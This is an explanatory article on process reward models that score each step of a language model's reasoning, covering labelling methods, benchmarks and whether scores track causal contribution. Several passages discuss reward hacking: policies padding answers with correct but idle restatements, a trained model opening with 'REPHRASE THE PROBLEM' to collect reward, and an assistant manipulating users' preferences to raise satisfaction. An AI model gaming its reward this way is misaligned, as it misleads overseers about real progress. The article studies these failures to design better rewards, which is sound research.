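# Process reward models: whether intermediate rewards track causal contribution

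## How step-level rewards are made and what they could measure

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's written reasoning, given the problem and the steps before it. Researchers use the scores to choose among finished answers, to steer a model while it works on a problem, and to train it. Early PRMs graded mathematical solutions, which divide naturally into lines. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) lists later applications in code, machine translation, medical reasoning, web navigation and questions about images.

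All of these uses rest on the assumption that a high-scoring step contributed to the result. Whether it did depends on what the score measures, which depends mostly on how people made the PRM's training labels.

### Steps, policies and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and on a hard problem it usually writes out its reasoning before answering. A step is a contiguous piece of that reasoning, usually a line or a paragraph. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser), a step is one action.

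Step boundaries are chosen partly for convenience. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start each step on a new line, so that splitting a solution into steps required no judgement. Some later methods merge adjacent lines, and others split the solution according to the model's confidence (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). A step can be as short as a single token or as long as the whole response (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*). The longer the steps, the more likely it is that one score covers both a good line and a bad one.

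The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns probabilities to possible next steps, given the problem and what it has written so far. The simplest way to reward a policy is an outcome reward, a single number for the finished attempt, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. When a program can check the answer, this reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it provides very little information because one number covers the whole attempt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of a reasoning text at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and above 30,000 for the hardest competition problems, while an agent's run often reaches several hundred thousand. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing the praise or blame for an outcome among the steps that led to it. A PRM is one proposed solution, which gives a number at every step instead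 of one number at the end.

### Where the labels come from

A PRM is normally a language model itself, which researchers train further on steps that carry labels. In the plainest design, which the surveys call discriminative, the network takes the problem and the first t steps as input and outputs a score r between 0 and 1 for step t. If the label is y (1 for a good step, 0 for a bad one, or something in between), training minimises the cross-entropy

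−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ].

For a single step, the loss is smallest when r equals y. Many steps that the network can't distinguish have different labels, and for those the loss is smallest when r equals their average label. A well-trained PRM therefore estimates the average label for steps of that kind, so the meaning of its score depends on how the labels were defined. Generative PRMs first write a critique of the step, and the score is then often the probability that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" as its verdict. This takes more computing time but produces text that a person can read. The verdict still depends on a standard for what a good step is, whether that standard comes from labels or from the wording of a prompt.

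Labels come from three sources, the oldest of which is human judgement. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Their instructions define a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. So even the standard example of a correctness label partly reflects the labeller's judgement of contribution. Human labels are expensive because the labeller must be able to follow the mathematics, and *SCAN* (2025) gives that cost as the reason researchers looked for substitutes.

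One substitute is the rollout, a single sampled completion of the solution from a given point. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. It estimates this by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and comparing the results with the known answer. Nobody reads the step itself, so the label reflects how well that particular model tends to do after it. The method requires problems whose answers are already known.

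The remaining source of labels is a large general-purpose language model, which a researcher prompts to read the solution and mark each step. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". *SCAN* describes such an approach as distilling the error-detection ability of large models into smaller PRMs. That description seems right, because each label is the judge's assessment of whether a step is correct, and is limited by any weaknesses the judge has in detecting errors.

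*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the three sources as rivals, but many projects combine them. According to Liu and colleagues, some use the labels that rollouts and a judging model agree on. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that uses a human annotator only where the automatic signals are uncertain. Combining sources can remove noise, but it also makes it harder to say what the resulting number estimates, because agreement between an estimate of future success and an opinion about correctness is different from either one.

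### What the scores are for

The most direct use of step scores is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to the same problem and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires combining the step scores into one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is read as the probability that its step is correct and the scores are treated as independent. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score. Under either rule, one low step score gives the whole solution a low score.

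A PRM can also be used earlier, during guided search. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores each partial solution, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions each round, while tree search keeps more branches and can return to them. An outcome check can't score a branch until it is complete, so search is the clearest use for step-level scores. For this purpose, though, the score needs to predict whether a partial solution is worth continuing, and the soundness of its steps so far is only indirect evidence of that.

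Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of step scores. The policy writes solutions, and training uses the scores as rewards, raising the probability of steps that earned more than expected. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats how to convert raw step scores into the rewards or advantages that the algorithms require as the main technical question. A mistaken score in best-of-N selection affects one answer, but the same mistake repeated over thousands of training problems changes the policy, which learns to produce whatever scores well. When this raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, it is usually called reward hacking.

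Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the most common algorithm in this literature. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about the same size as the policy, to predict expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of G attempts at each question and compares their rewards. Every token in attempt i receives the same advantage, (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation), with the mean and standard deviation computed over the group. If four of ten attempts are right, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each token gets about +1.22 in a right attempt and −0.82 in a wrong one. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no learning signal, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure.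 *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for process rewards, in which a PRM scores the end of every step and the algorithm normalises those scores across the whole group. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it.

### Value, action value and advantage

The word "advantage" has an older and more exact meaning in reinforcement learning, and most of the dispute over process rewards is easier to follow with it in hand. Let s be a state: the problem together with the steps written so far. Let a be a possible next step, and let R be the outcome reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

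- V(s), the value, is the expected reward when the policy continues from s. Since R is 0 or 1, this is simply the probability of success.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected reward when the next step is a and the policy continues from there.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is the change in value that step a brings about.

In a written solution, the state after step a is s with a appended, so Q(s, a) is the value of the longer text. The advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it. For an agent, the next state also depends on how the environment responds (a page loads, a command fails), so Q(s, a) averages over the possible responses.

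V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps the policy might write, so the advantages at any point average to zero under the policy, and a step earns credit only if it is better than the policy's average step at that point. When the advantages are summed over a written solution, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the starting value. The advantages therefore divide among the steps the part of the result that was not expected at the start.

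V and Q depend on the policy as well as the text. The same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.1 under a weak one.

### Four things a step score may measure

The most familiar thing a step-level reward could measure is correctness. A step is correct if it is true and follows from what came before, regardless of who wrote it or what happened next. A reward could also measure value, meaning the probability of success once the step is in place. Liu and colleagues' main distinction between PRM labels is whether they measure correctness or value, and they note that a logically correct step need not have a higher probability of leading to a correct answer.

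They group advantage with value, but it should be treated separately. A late step in a nearly finished solution has a high value whatever it says, because the earlier steps have already solved most of the problem, but its advantage may be zero. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) uses this difference to propose that the reward for a step should measure progress, defined as the change in the likelihood of a correct response from before the step to after it.

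A step-level reward could also measure counterfactual necessity, which is whether the result would have been different without the step. Zhang expresses a step's causal contribution as a contrast between two branches that start from the same state and continue under the same conditions, one with the actual step and the other with a reference step in its place. The reference can be chosen freely, and the choice determines what the contrast measures. If the reference is whatever the policy would have written instead, the contrast is the advantage. If the reference is no step at all, and nothing later in the solution may make up for the gap, the contrast measures necessity.

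### A worked example

The task is to add the multiples of 3 up to 20. The answer is 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 = 63. Suppose a weak policy writes the six steps below and solves this problem 40% of the time, so the value at the start is 0.40. The values are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the task | Yes | 0.40 | 0.00 |
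| 2. List the multiples: 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | Yes | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 3. Factor the sum as 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) | Yes | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| 4. Add 1 + 2 + … + 6 and get 20 | No | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 5. Recheck the addition and get 21 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| 6. Multiply: 3 × 21 = 63 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The advantages sum to 0.60, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting value of 0.40.

The correctness column rates five of the six steps equally, but their values in the advantage column differ. Restating the task is correct but doesn't change the policy's chance of success. Factoring the sum leaves only the numbers from 1 to 6 to add and one multiplication to do, which doubles the chance of success. The recheck raises the chance by just as much, but only because it fixes an error in step 4. If step 4 had been right, the same check would still have been correct, but its advantage would have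 been close to zero.

In the value column, the wrong addition has a value of 0.50, because this policy corrects such slips about half the time. That is higher than the value after either of the two correct opening steps, so a PRM that had learned values perfectly would score the error above the list of multiples. The score would be correct as an estimate of how likely the solution is to succeed from that point, but misleading as a grade for the step.

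Ranking the steps by necessity gives yet another ordering. If we remove step 6 and keep the other lines, the solution stops at 21 without an answer. Step 6 is therefore necessary, yet its advantage is only 0.05, because a policy that has reached 21 will nearly always go on to multiply. The restatement is not necessary, and neither is the wrong addition, since the recheck produces 21 with or without it. The recheck is necessary if we carry the 20 forward without it, because the answer is then 60. Factoring looks indispensable because the remaining lines don't follow without it, but a policy that continues freely from the list of multiples still succeeds 45% of the time, by adding the six numbers directly or by thinking of the factoring itself. We therefore can't tell from the solution alone whether step 3 was necessary, because that depends on what we allow to happen in its place.

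The label sources also give different results for these six lines. Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, a labeller would presumably mark the restatement neutral, the list and the factoring positive, and the addition negative. Their later data collection ended each task at the first negative step, so the recheck, which ties for the largest advantage in the solution, would get no label. Soft rollout labels, which record the share of completions that succeed, match the value column up to sampling error. A hard label counts a step as good if any completion succeeds. Eight rollouts from step 4 would include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 99.6%, so the wrong addition would almost certainly be labelled good. A judging model would reproduce the correctness column if it caught the mistake, and would mark all six steps good if it did not. Outcome-only GRPO, in the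 group of ten with four successes, would assign +1.22 to every token in this solution, including those in the mistake.

How much these disagreements matter depends on how the PRM is used. In best-of-N selection, a PRM that predicted the correctness column perfectly would give this solution a score of zero under both the product rule and the minimum rule, even though its answer is right. That does no harm as long as another sample reaches 63 without an error. In guided search, ranking candidate steps from the same partial solution by action value or by advantage gives the same order, because V(s) is the same for all of them. The rankings can differ when the search compares branches from different partial solutions. In reinforcement learning, the choice of measure matters a good deal. A policy rewarded for every correct line could collect more reward by restating the task three times, whereas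 under exact advantages the extra restatements would earn nothing.

Except for the correctness column, the table also depends on which policy is solving the problem. If a policy succeeds at the task 99% of the time, no opening step can have an advantage above 0.01. A grader who sees only the text can in principle fill in the correctness column, but filling in the others requires knowing, or guessing well, what the policy would have done next.

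Whether process rewards track causal contribution depends on which of these four quantities a PRM's score follows when they disagree. Only advantage and necessity can reasonably be called causal, because they compare a step with its alternatives or its absence. A score might instead follow correctness, though a step that only restates earlier work can be fully correct, or value, though earlier steps may have secured most of it. It might also follow none of the four and rise with features of the text that tended to accompany good labels in the training data, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. The definitions also don't establish whether a policy trained on scores that do track advantage or necessity ends up solving more problems than one trained on correctness or on the final answer alone.

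## The view that a reward should say whether each step is correct

The simplest view is that process rewards should be based on correctness, the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on which model is solving the problem. On this view, a step earns full reward if it is valid and none if it isn't, regardless of what the policy writes next or whether the final answer is correct.

The best argument for this view comes from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model rewarded only for final answers during training. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model reached the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the sentence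 "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". An outcome reward gives this solution full reward, so training on it makes such sentences more likely. A program that filters out wrong answers can't remove this solution, which misleads a student who reads it to learn the method.

Uesato and colleagues also make a safety argument. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later change in users' preferences can't raise the rating of the action that caused it, so training does not favour actions that change preferences in this way.

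Both arguments assume that people can tell whether a step is right. They mostly can in school mathematics, though they disagree more than one might expect. Uesato and colleagues threw out about 20% of their step labels because the annotators agreed too rarely with their peers or the problem was ambiguous.

### Outcome and process feedback on school mathematics

Their study was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version, the researchers prompted the model with five examples, sampled many solutions per problem, and trained it on those that reached the right answer. The outcome-based version needs people to supply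 only the final answer, which takes a few tokens per question, while a full solution takes hundreds.

They also trained two reward models to pick the best of 96 sampled solutions. For the outcome-supervised model, every step in a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. For the PRM, annotators marked the first "major mistake" in each solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. By the second criterion, even a true statement counts as a mistake if it leads to a dead end.

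In the table, reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, according to human raters.

| Training of the policy | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
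| Imitation | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers alone made reasoning errors more often. The reasoning figures are noisy. That model's 19.8% error rate is an average over raters, and it becomes 7.9% if both raters must see an error and 31.7% if one is enough. The imitation model's range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

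The outcome model's performance is awkward for this view. Although trained without step labels, it cut reasoning errors almost as much as the PRM. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer, so a model trained to predict outcomes learns to check steps instead. They warn against generalising this result beyond mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other domains bad conduct may improve the outcome, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. The study therefore supports the claim that final-answer training can leave bad reasoning in place, but it gives little reason to collect step labels for the kind of problems it tested.

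### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH, a set of competition questions) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To choose solutions for labelling, they repeatedly retrained the PRM and looked for ones that it scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, the dataset contains a disproportionate number of failed solutions. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

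They labelled each solution only up to its first error, partly to keep the comparison fair. For a correct solution, outcome and process labels both show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but only the process label shows where, so any advantage of the PRM should come from knowing the location. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for stopping at the first error in their own test set: once a later step uses an earlier false conclusion, it is hard to decide whether the later step is itself flawed.

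The researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Choosing the solution with the highest PRM score solved 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. On recent school and competition exams in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with 100 samples per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

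These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and was sampled at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to label identical sets of solutions for training small reward models. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Among outcome labels, those based on the large PRM's assessment of the whole solution worked better than those based on checking the final answer. The researchers argue that this is because the answer check rewards solutions that are right by luck or because errors cancel, which directly supports the argument about wrong reasoning.

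"Let's Verify Step by Step" evaluates its reward models by final answers, so the best-known evidence for rewarding correct steps is that scores for step correctness predict outcomes well. The paper deliberately does not train the policy on these scores, so it does not show what happens when a model is trained on them.

### Tests of error-finding

Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect test of whether a PRM recognises errors, and two benchmarks now test this directly. ProcessBench has 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems, in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there was none. A PRM must do the same, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it can't do well by marking every solution correct. For example, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of flawed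 solutions on the Omni-MATH subset and correctly found no error in 86.1% of sound ones, for an F1 of 44.3.

PRMBench has 6,216 cases. Language models inserted errors of prescribed types into solutions, and people then checked the results. The nine categories include circular reasoning, missing prerequisites and needless steps. The score is the average of the F1 scores for flawed and sound reasoning.

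Both benchmarks are mathematical. Sun and colleagues' test set, LSR-Ben, has 3,595 cases in science and logic, and they found PRMs markedly worse at detecting errors there. PRMs were also more likely to miss errors than general language models prompted to look for them. The human annotation was messier too. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 76.4% of the cases in the final set, and about 15% of the solutions were dropped before that stage.

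### Newer ways to label and train

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get more out of each human label, or to do without human labels. She, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *R-PRM*. They gave a large model steps from PRM800K, had it write an analysis of each step ending in a yes-or-no verdict, and kept only the analyses whose verdict matched the human label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write such analyses, using about 289,000 examples. They then used direct preference optimization on 269,000 pairs of analyses of the same step, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, to raise the probability of the right one. In use, the score for a step is the average probability of "yes" over ten separate analyses.

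In one of their cases, the analysis caught an error that two PRMs that score steps directly had missed. The task is to find the smallest two-digit prime whose reversal is not prime. The solution stops at 23, because 32 is not prime, without checking 19. It is right that 23 meets the condition but wrong that 23 is the smallest such prime, because 19 reversed is 91, which is 7 × 13. The two direct scorers gave this step 0.99 and 0.86, while the analysing model went back to check 19 and gave it 0.05.

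Formal problems offer labels that need no human judgement. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to build chains of reasoning with a known first error. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, start from planning problems such as stacking blocks or moving parcels, written in a formal language that specifies which actions are legal in each state. A planning program computes an optimal plan, and fixed rules grade each possible action:

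- 0 if the action is illegal in the current state
- 0.25 if it is legal but makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if it is valid but lies on no optimal plan
- 1 if it lies on an optimal plan.

Templates turn the actions into sentences. The method produced about 985,000 graded steps from 14,714 problems. Pisano and Navigli mixed these steps with existing mathematical data to train PRMs that predict each step's grade as a number.

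These grades partly measure progress as well as correctness, since a legal but wasteful move gets 0.5 or 0.75. They don't measure the chance of success, because a perfect planner would still reach the goal after any move graded 0.5 or higher. The three grades in that range differ in efficiency. The scale still puts legality first, since a legal move that makes the goal unreachable scores higher than an illegal one.

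| PRM | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Written analysis, same labels | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Written analysis, after preference training | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Graded scoring, trained on PRM800K | 60.6 | – |
| The same, with planning data | 62.9 | – |
| Graded scoring, trained on rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | 30.4 | 54.0 |
| The same, with planning data | 44.0 | 61.0 |
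| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| The same, with planning data | 73.6 | 67.5 |

She and colleagues report a gain of 11.9 points on ProcessBench over the best earlier model trained on the same labels. But they list that model's average as 58.5 when its four subset scores average 56.5, so the gain is nearer 14 points. Part of it comes from extra computing, since increasing the analyses per step from two to four raised the score from 62.8 to 67.6. Their PRMBench result needs more caution because that benchmark is built from PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli leave out every model trained on PRM800K for this reason, which is why the table has gaps.

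The planning data helped most where the original labels were weakest and barely helped the strongest PRM. The model trained on PRM800K gained mostly on grade-school problems, and its Omni-MATH score fell slightly, from 53.2 to 51.6. The effect was larger outside mathematics. The same model's average F1 rose from 27.6 to 33.5 on a benchmark covering biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. So checking whether an action's preconditions hold seems to carry over at least partly to ordinary prose. All of these PRMs still score below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, which scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to find the errors.

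Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object to the habit of stopping at the first error. Current reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes, and a label that ends at the mistake can't record the correction. Their PRM estimates two probabilities at each step: α, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound so far, and β, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If p is the probability that the reasoning currently contains no unresolved error, then

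p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t, with p_0 = 1.

In the earlier example of adding multiples of 3, if the wrong addition has α = 0.9, the score falls to 0.10. If the recheck that follows has α = 0 and β = 0.9, the score recovers to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.91. Under the labelling rule that Uesato and colleagues used, the recheck and every other step after the error would count as incorrect.

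Gan and colleagues trained their model on a random 20% of PRM800K for the intermediate values of p and on a larger set of outcome labels for the final value. The final value depends on every α and β before it, so training on the outcome labels also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps. Compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, they report results that are on average 5.6% better when the scores guide a beam search and 2.1% better when the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. However, PRM800K stops at the first error, so it has almost no examples of repairs. The evidence for a repair is therefore mostly a right final answer, which proponents of the correctness view distrust. The researchers reduce this problem, but can't remove it, by taking outcome labels from a dataset that a judging model had already filtered.

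### Correct steps that contribute nothing

A correctness label gives full marks to a step that is true but useless, and these refinements don't change that. The break-and-repair model also gives full marks to a restatement, because it doesn't make sound reasoning unsound. Only the planning grades give wasted steps a lower score.

PRMBench's category for needless steps shows that existing PRMs are poor at detecting them. Eight of the nine earlier PRMs that She and colleagues compared scored below 50. A model that accepted every step would score near 50, because it would score very high on sound steps and zero on flawed ones. The exception was ReasonEval, which scored 61.0 and whose designers had it assess redundancy as well as validity. Better training on correctness doesn't seem to close the gap. Preference training raised the analysing model's average on the soundness categories from 66.4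 to 71.2, but its score on needless steps went from 52.7 to 52.2.

A defender of the view can fairly reply that correctness labels were never meant to measure usefulness. A proofreader who passes a dull but accurate sentence has not made a mistake. A trainer who also wants concise solutions needs a separate label for conciseness.

Scoring each step for correctness is good enough for choosing among finished solutions. The score can no longer affect what the policy writes, and what matters is whether an error remains. A restatement that scores 1 changes neither the product of the step scores nor their minimum. Real scores fall a little short of 1, so twenty restatements at 0.98 each would cut the product by a third, but this flaw in the product rule is easy to fix. In practice, the accuracy of the PRMs limits selection. When She and colleagues chose among eight solutions per problem on six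 mathematical test sets, their model solved 49.6% on average, compared with 48.0% for a majority vote, and none of the nine earlier PRMs beat the vote.

In guided search the reply is weaker, because a perfect correctness score would rate the restatement and the factoring in the earlier example equally. When Uesato et al. chose after every step instead of at the end, final-answer errors rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. She et al. found almost no difference between the two methods (49.4% against 49.6%), so the harm may be small when the policy rarely proposes idle steps.

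The reply may fail during training, because the policy adapts to the score. If the reward is the average correctness of the steps, a six-step solution with one error earns 0.83, and adding six correct restatements raises that to 0.92 without fixing the error. A policy can also avoid mistakes by avoiding difficult steps or writing empty ones. Restatements and empty steps can earn full marks because a step's reward ignores what follows from it, the same property that protected against manipulation in the safety argument.

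No such damage appeared in the one experiment here that trained a policy directly on human correctness labels. In the last row of the first table, reinforcement learning on the PRM gave 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% reasoning error, about as good as anything in the study. But Uesato and colleagues' setup gave the policy little opportunity to pad its solutions. At each point the policy proposed 96 candidate steps, the PRM picked one, and the policy later imitated the result, with at most 15 steps per solution and no reward that accumulated with length. Without a reward model to choose among samples, the policy trained this way got 34.4% of answers wrong, compared with 31.2% for the policy trained on the outcome model and 35.0% for the one trained on final answers. That would fit a preference for safe steps over useful ones, although the two reward-model methods also differed in whether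 they selected single steps or whole solutions.

Later work tends to keep correctness scores in training but limit their role. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM outputs can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer. It uses step scores only when the outcome rewards in a group are identical and so provide no signal. A correct restatement can still earn credit on problems where every attempt fails, but it can't outweigh a right answer on problems where some attempts succeed.

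## The view that a reward should say how far each step raises the chance of success

A policy rewarded by advantage instead of correctness has nothing to gain from true but idle steps. The main argument for rewarding advantage, though, comes from how policies learn. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, sample solutions and then move the network's parameters θ in the direction

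E[ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · A(s_t, a_t) ].

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to step a_t after the partial solution s_t, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes the step more likely. The advantage determines how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. A step with an advantage of +0.45 becomes more likely, a step with −0.40 becomes less likely, and a step with zero is left unchanged. The formula has no term for whether a step is correct. If the aim is more right answers, the advantage is already the mathematically correct weight, and the remaining problem is how to estimate it in practice.

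Outcome-only GRPO estimates how far each step raises the chance of success crudely, by giving every token in a solution the same number. The errors largely cancel over many samples, but in any one solution, training raises or lowers the probability of useless steps along with useful ones. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used rollouts to estimate the advantage of each step on a subset of the MATH problems and found that most steps had little or none. In one of their examples, a single step made the difference, and after it the model always finished correctly. If that is typical, most of the steps that an outcome reward reinforces or discourages have little or no effect on the outcome.

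### Success rates from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd*, an early attempt to get step labels from outcomes alone, uses both soft labels (the share of rollouts that succeed) and hard labels (whether any does). The researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, and a 7-billion-parameter "completer" model finished each solution eight times from every step. This labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained the PRM on the hard labels, which fitted an ordinary language-modelling pipeline.

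Neither label is an advantage, because neither subtracts the success rate before the step. The soft label estimates the value after the step, and *Rewarding Progress* also classifies it as a value estimate. In the earlier example of adding multiples of 3, the list of multiples would get a soft label near 0.45 and the final multiplication a label near 1, although each has an advantage of 0.05.

Hard labels are even further from measuring how much a step raises the chance of success. If the completer succeeds with probability p, a hard label from N rollouts is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a PRM trained on these labels estimates the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. Factoring the sum raised the chance of success in a single attempt from 0.45 to 0.90, but with eight attempts it raises the chance of at least one success only from 0.992 to almost exactly 1. Even subtracting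 consecutive scores would therefore show almost no contribution from one of the two most useful steps in the solution.

The labels were still useful. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the PRM got 44.5% of the MATH test problems right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for a majority vote. As a reward in PPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome model raised it to 31.3%. *Rewarding Progress* reports similarly small gains over outcome models, of 1 to 2%, for automatically labelled PRMs. These gains led its researchers to ask whether such PRMs were measuring the wrong thing.

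### Progress under a different policy

On this view, a success rate reflects both the quality of a step and the quality of the steps before it. Suppose a beam search can keep only two partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by success rate may keep the first and drop the second, although only the second made progress.

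The damage was plainer in reinforcement learning. When *Rewarding Progress* added a second policy's success rates to the reward, the trained model began its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line earned a positive reward because the second policy could often still solve the problem after it. Its advantage would have been close to zero, so a reward based on differences in value gives little reward for padding. In theory the two rewards are equivalent, because at any point they differ by the same amount, V(s), for every possible step. But that equivalence holds for an update that covers all the possible steps, while a real run samples only a few, and a bonus on each of them reinforces whatever the policy happened to write.

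The obvious choice would be to reward the policy with its own advantages. *Rewarding Progress* shows that this adds nothing in expectation. The gradient of the outcome reward already weights each step by the policy's own advantage, so adding α times the same advantage only multiplies the update by 1 + α. The researchers therefore measure progress under a separate policy μ, which they call the prover, and give each step the effective reward

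Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training. The first term stands for the chance of a right final answer, and α sets the weight of the second.

A prover that is too weak fails both before and after almost every step, and one that is too strong succeeds both times, so in either case the difference is near zero and the reward carries no information. A convenient way to adjust the prover's strength is to give it K attempts and count a success if any of them is right, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the advantage is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.42 with four and 0.03 with thirty-two. The same formula describes hard labels, so *Math-Shepherd* had in effect recorded values under a best-of-eight prover.

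The paper also derives a lower bound on how much one small update with learning rate η improves the policy. Up to a constant, the bound is

η · E_s[ Var_{a∼π} A^μ(s, a) + E_{a∼π} A^μ(s, a) A^π(s, a) ].

The variance is large when the prover's advantages differ widely across the steps the policy might write. The other term is positive when the prover's and policy's advantages tend to agree on which steps help, and negative when they tend to disagree. (The last lines of the proof put a minus sign before this term, which must be a slip, because the line they follow from has a plus.) The bound doesn't require the prover to be better than the policy at solving problems, but it does assume exact advantages, which no experiment on language models has.

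The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. For each policy, the researchers estimated success rates at more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 rollouts each, trained a network to predict them, and computed the prover's advantages from the predictions. Beam search with the effective reward was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome model, but that comparison changes both the search method and the reward. When both conditions used beam search, the effective reward was about eight times as compute-efficient as ranking by Q^π alone. Best-of-four provers did better than best-of-two and best-of-thirty-two, as the argument implies, and the 27-billion-parameter policy gained more with the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than with itself as prover.

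Reinforcement learning with the effective reward improved the 2-billion-parameter policy by 11% and the 9-billion-parameter policy by 15%. The gain over training on an outcome model was more than 7% according to the results section, but more than 6% according to the abstract. Training with the effective reward also needed five to six times fewer samples. The smaller model was the best prover for both policies, and each policy overtook it early in training.

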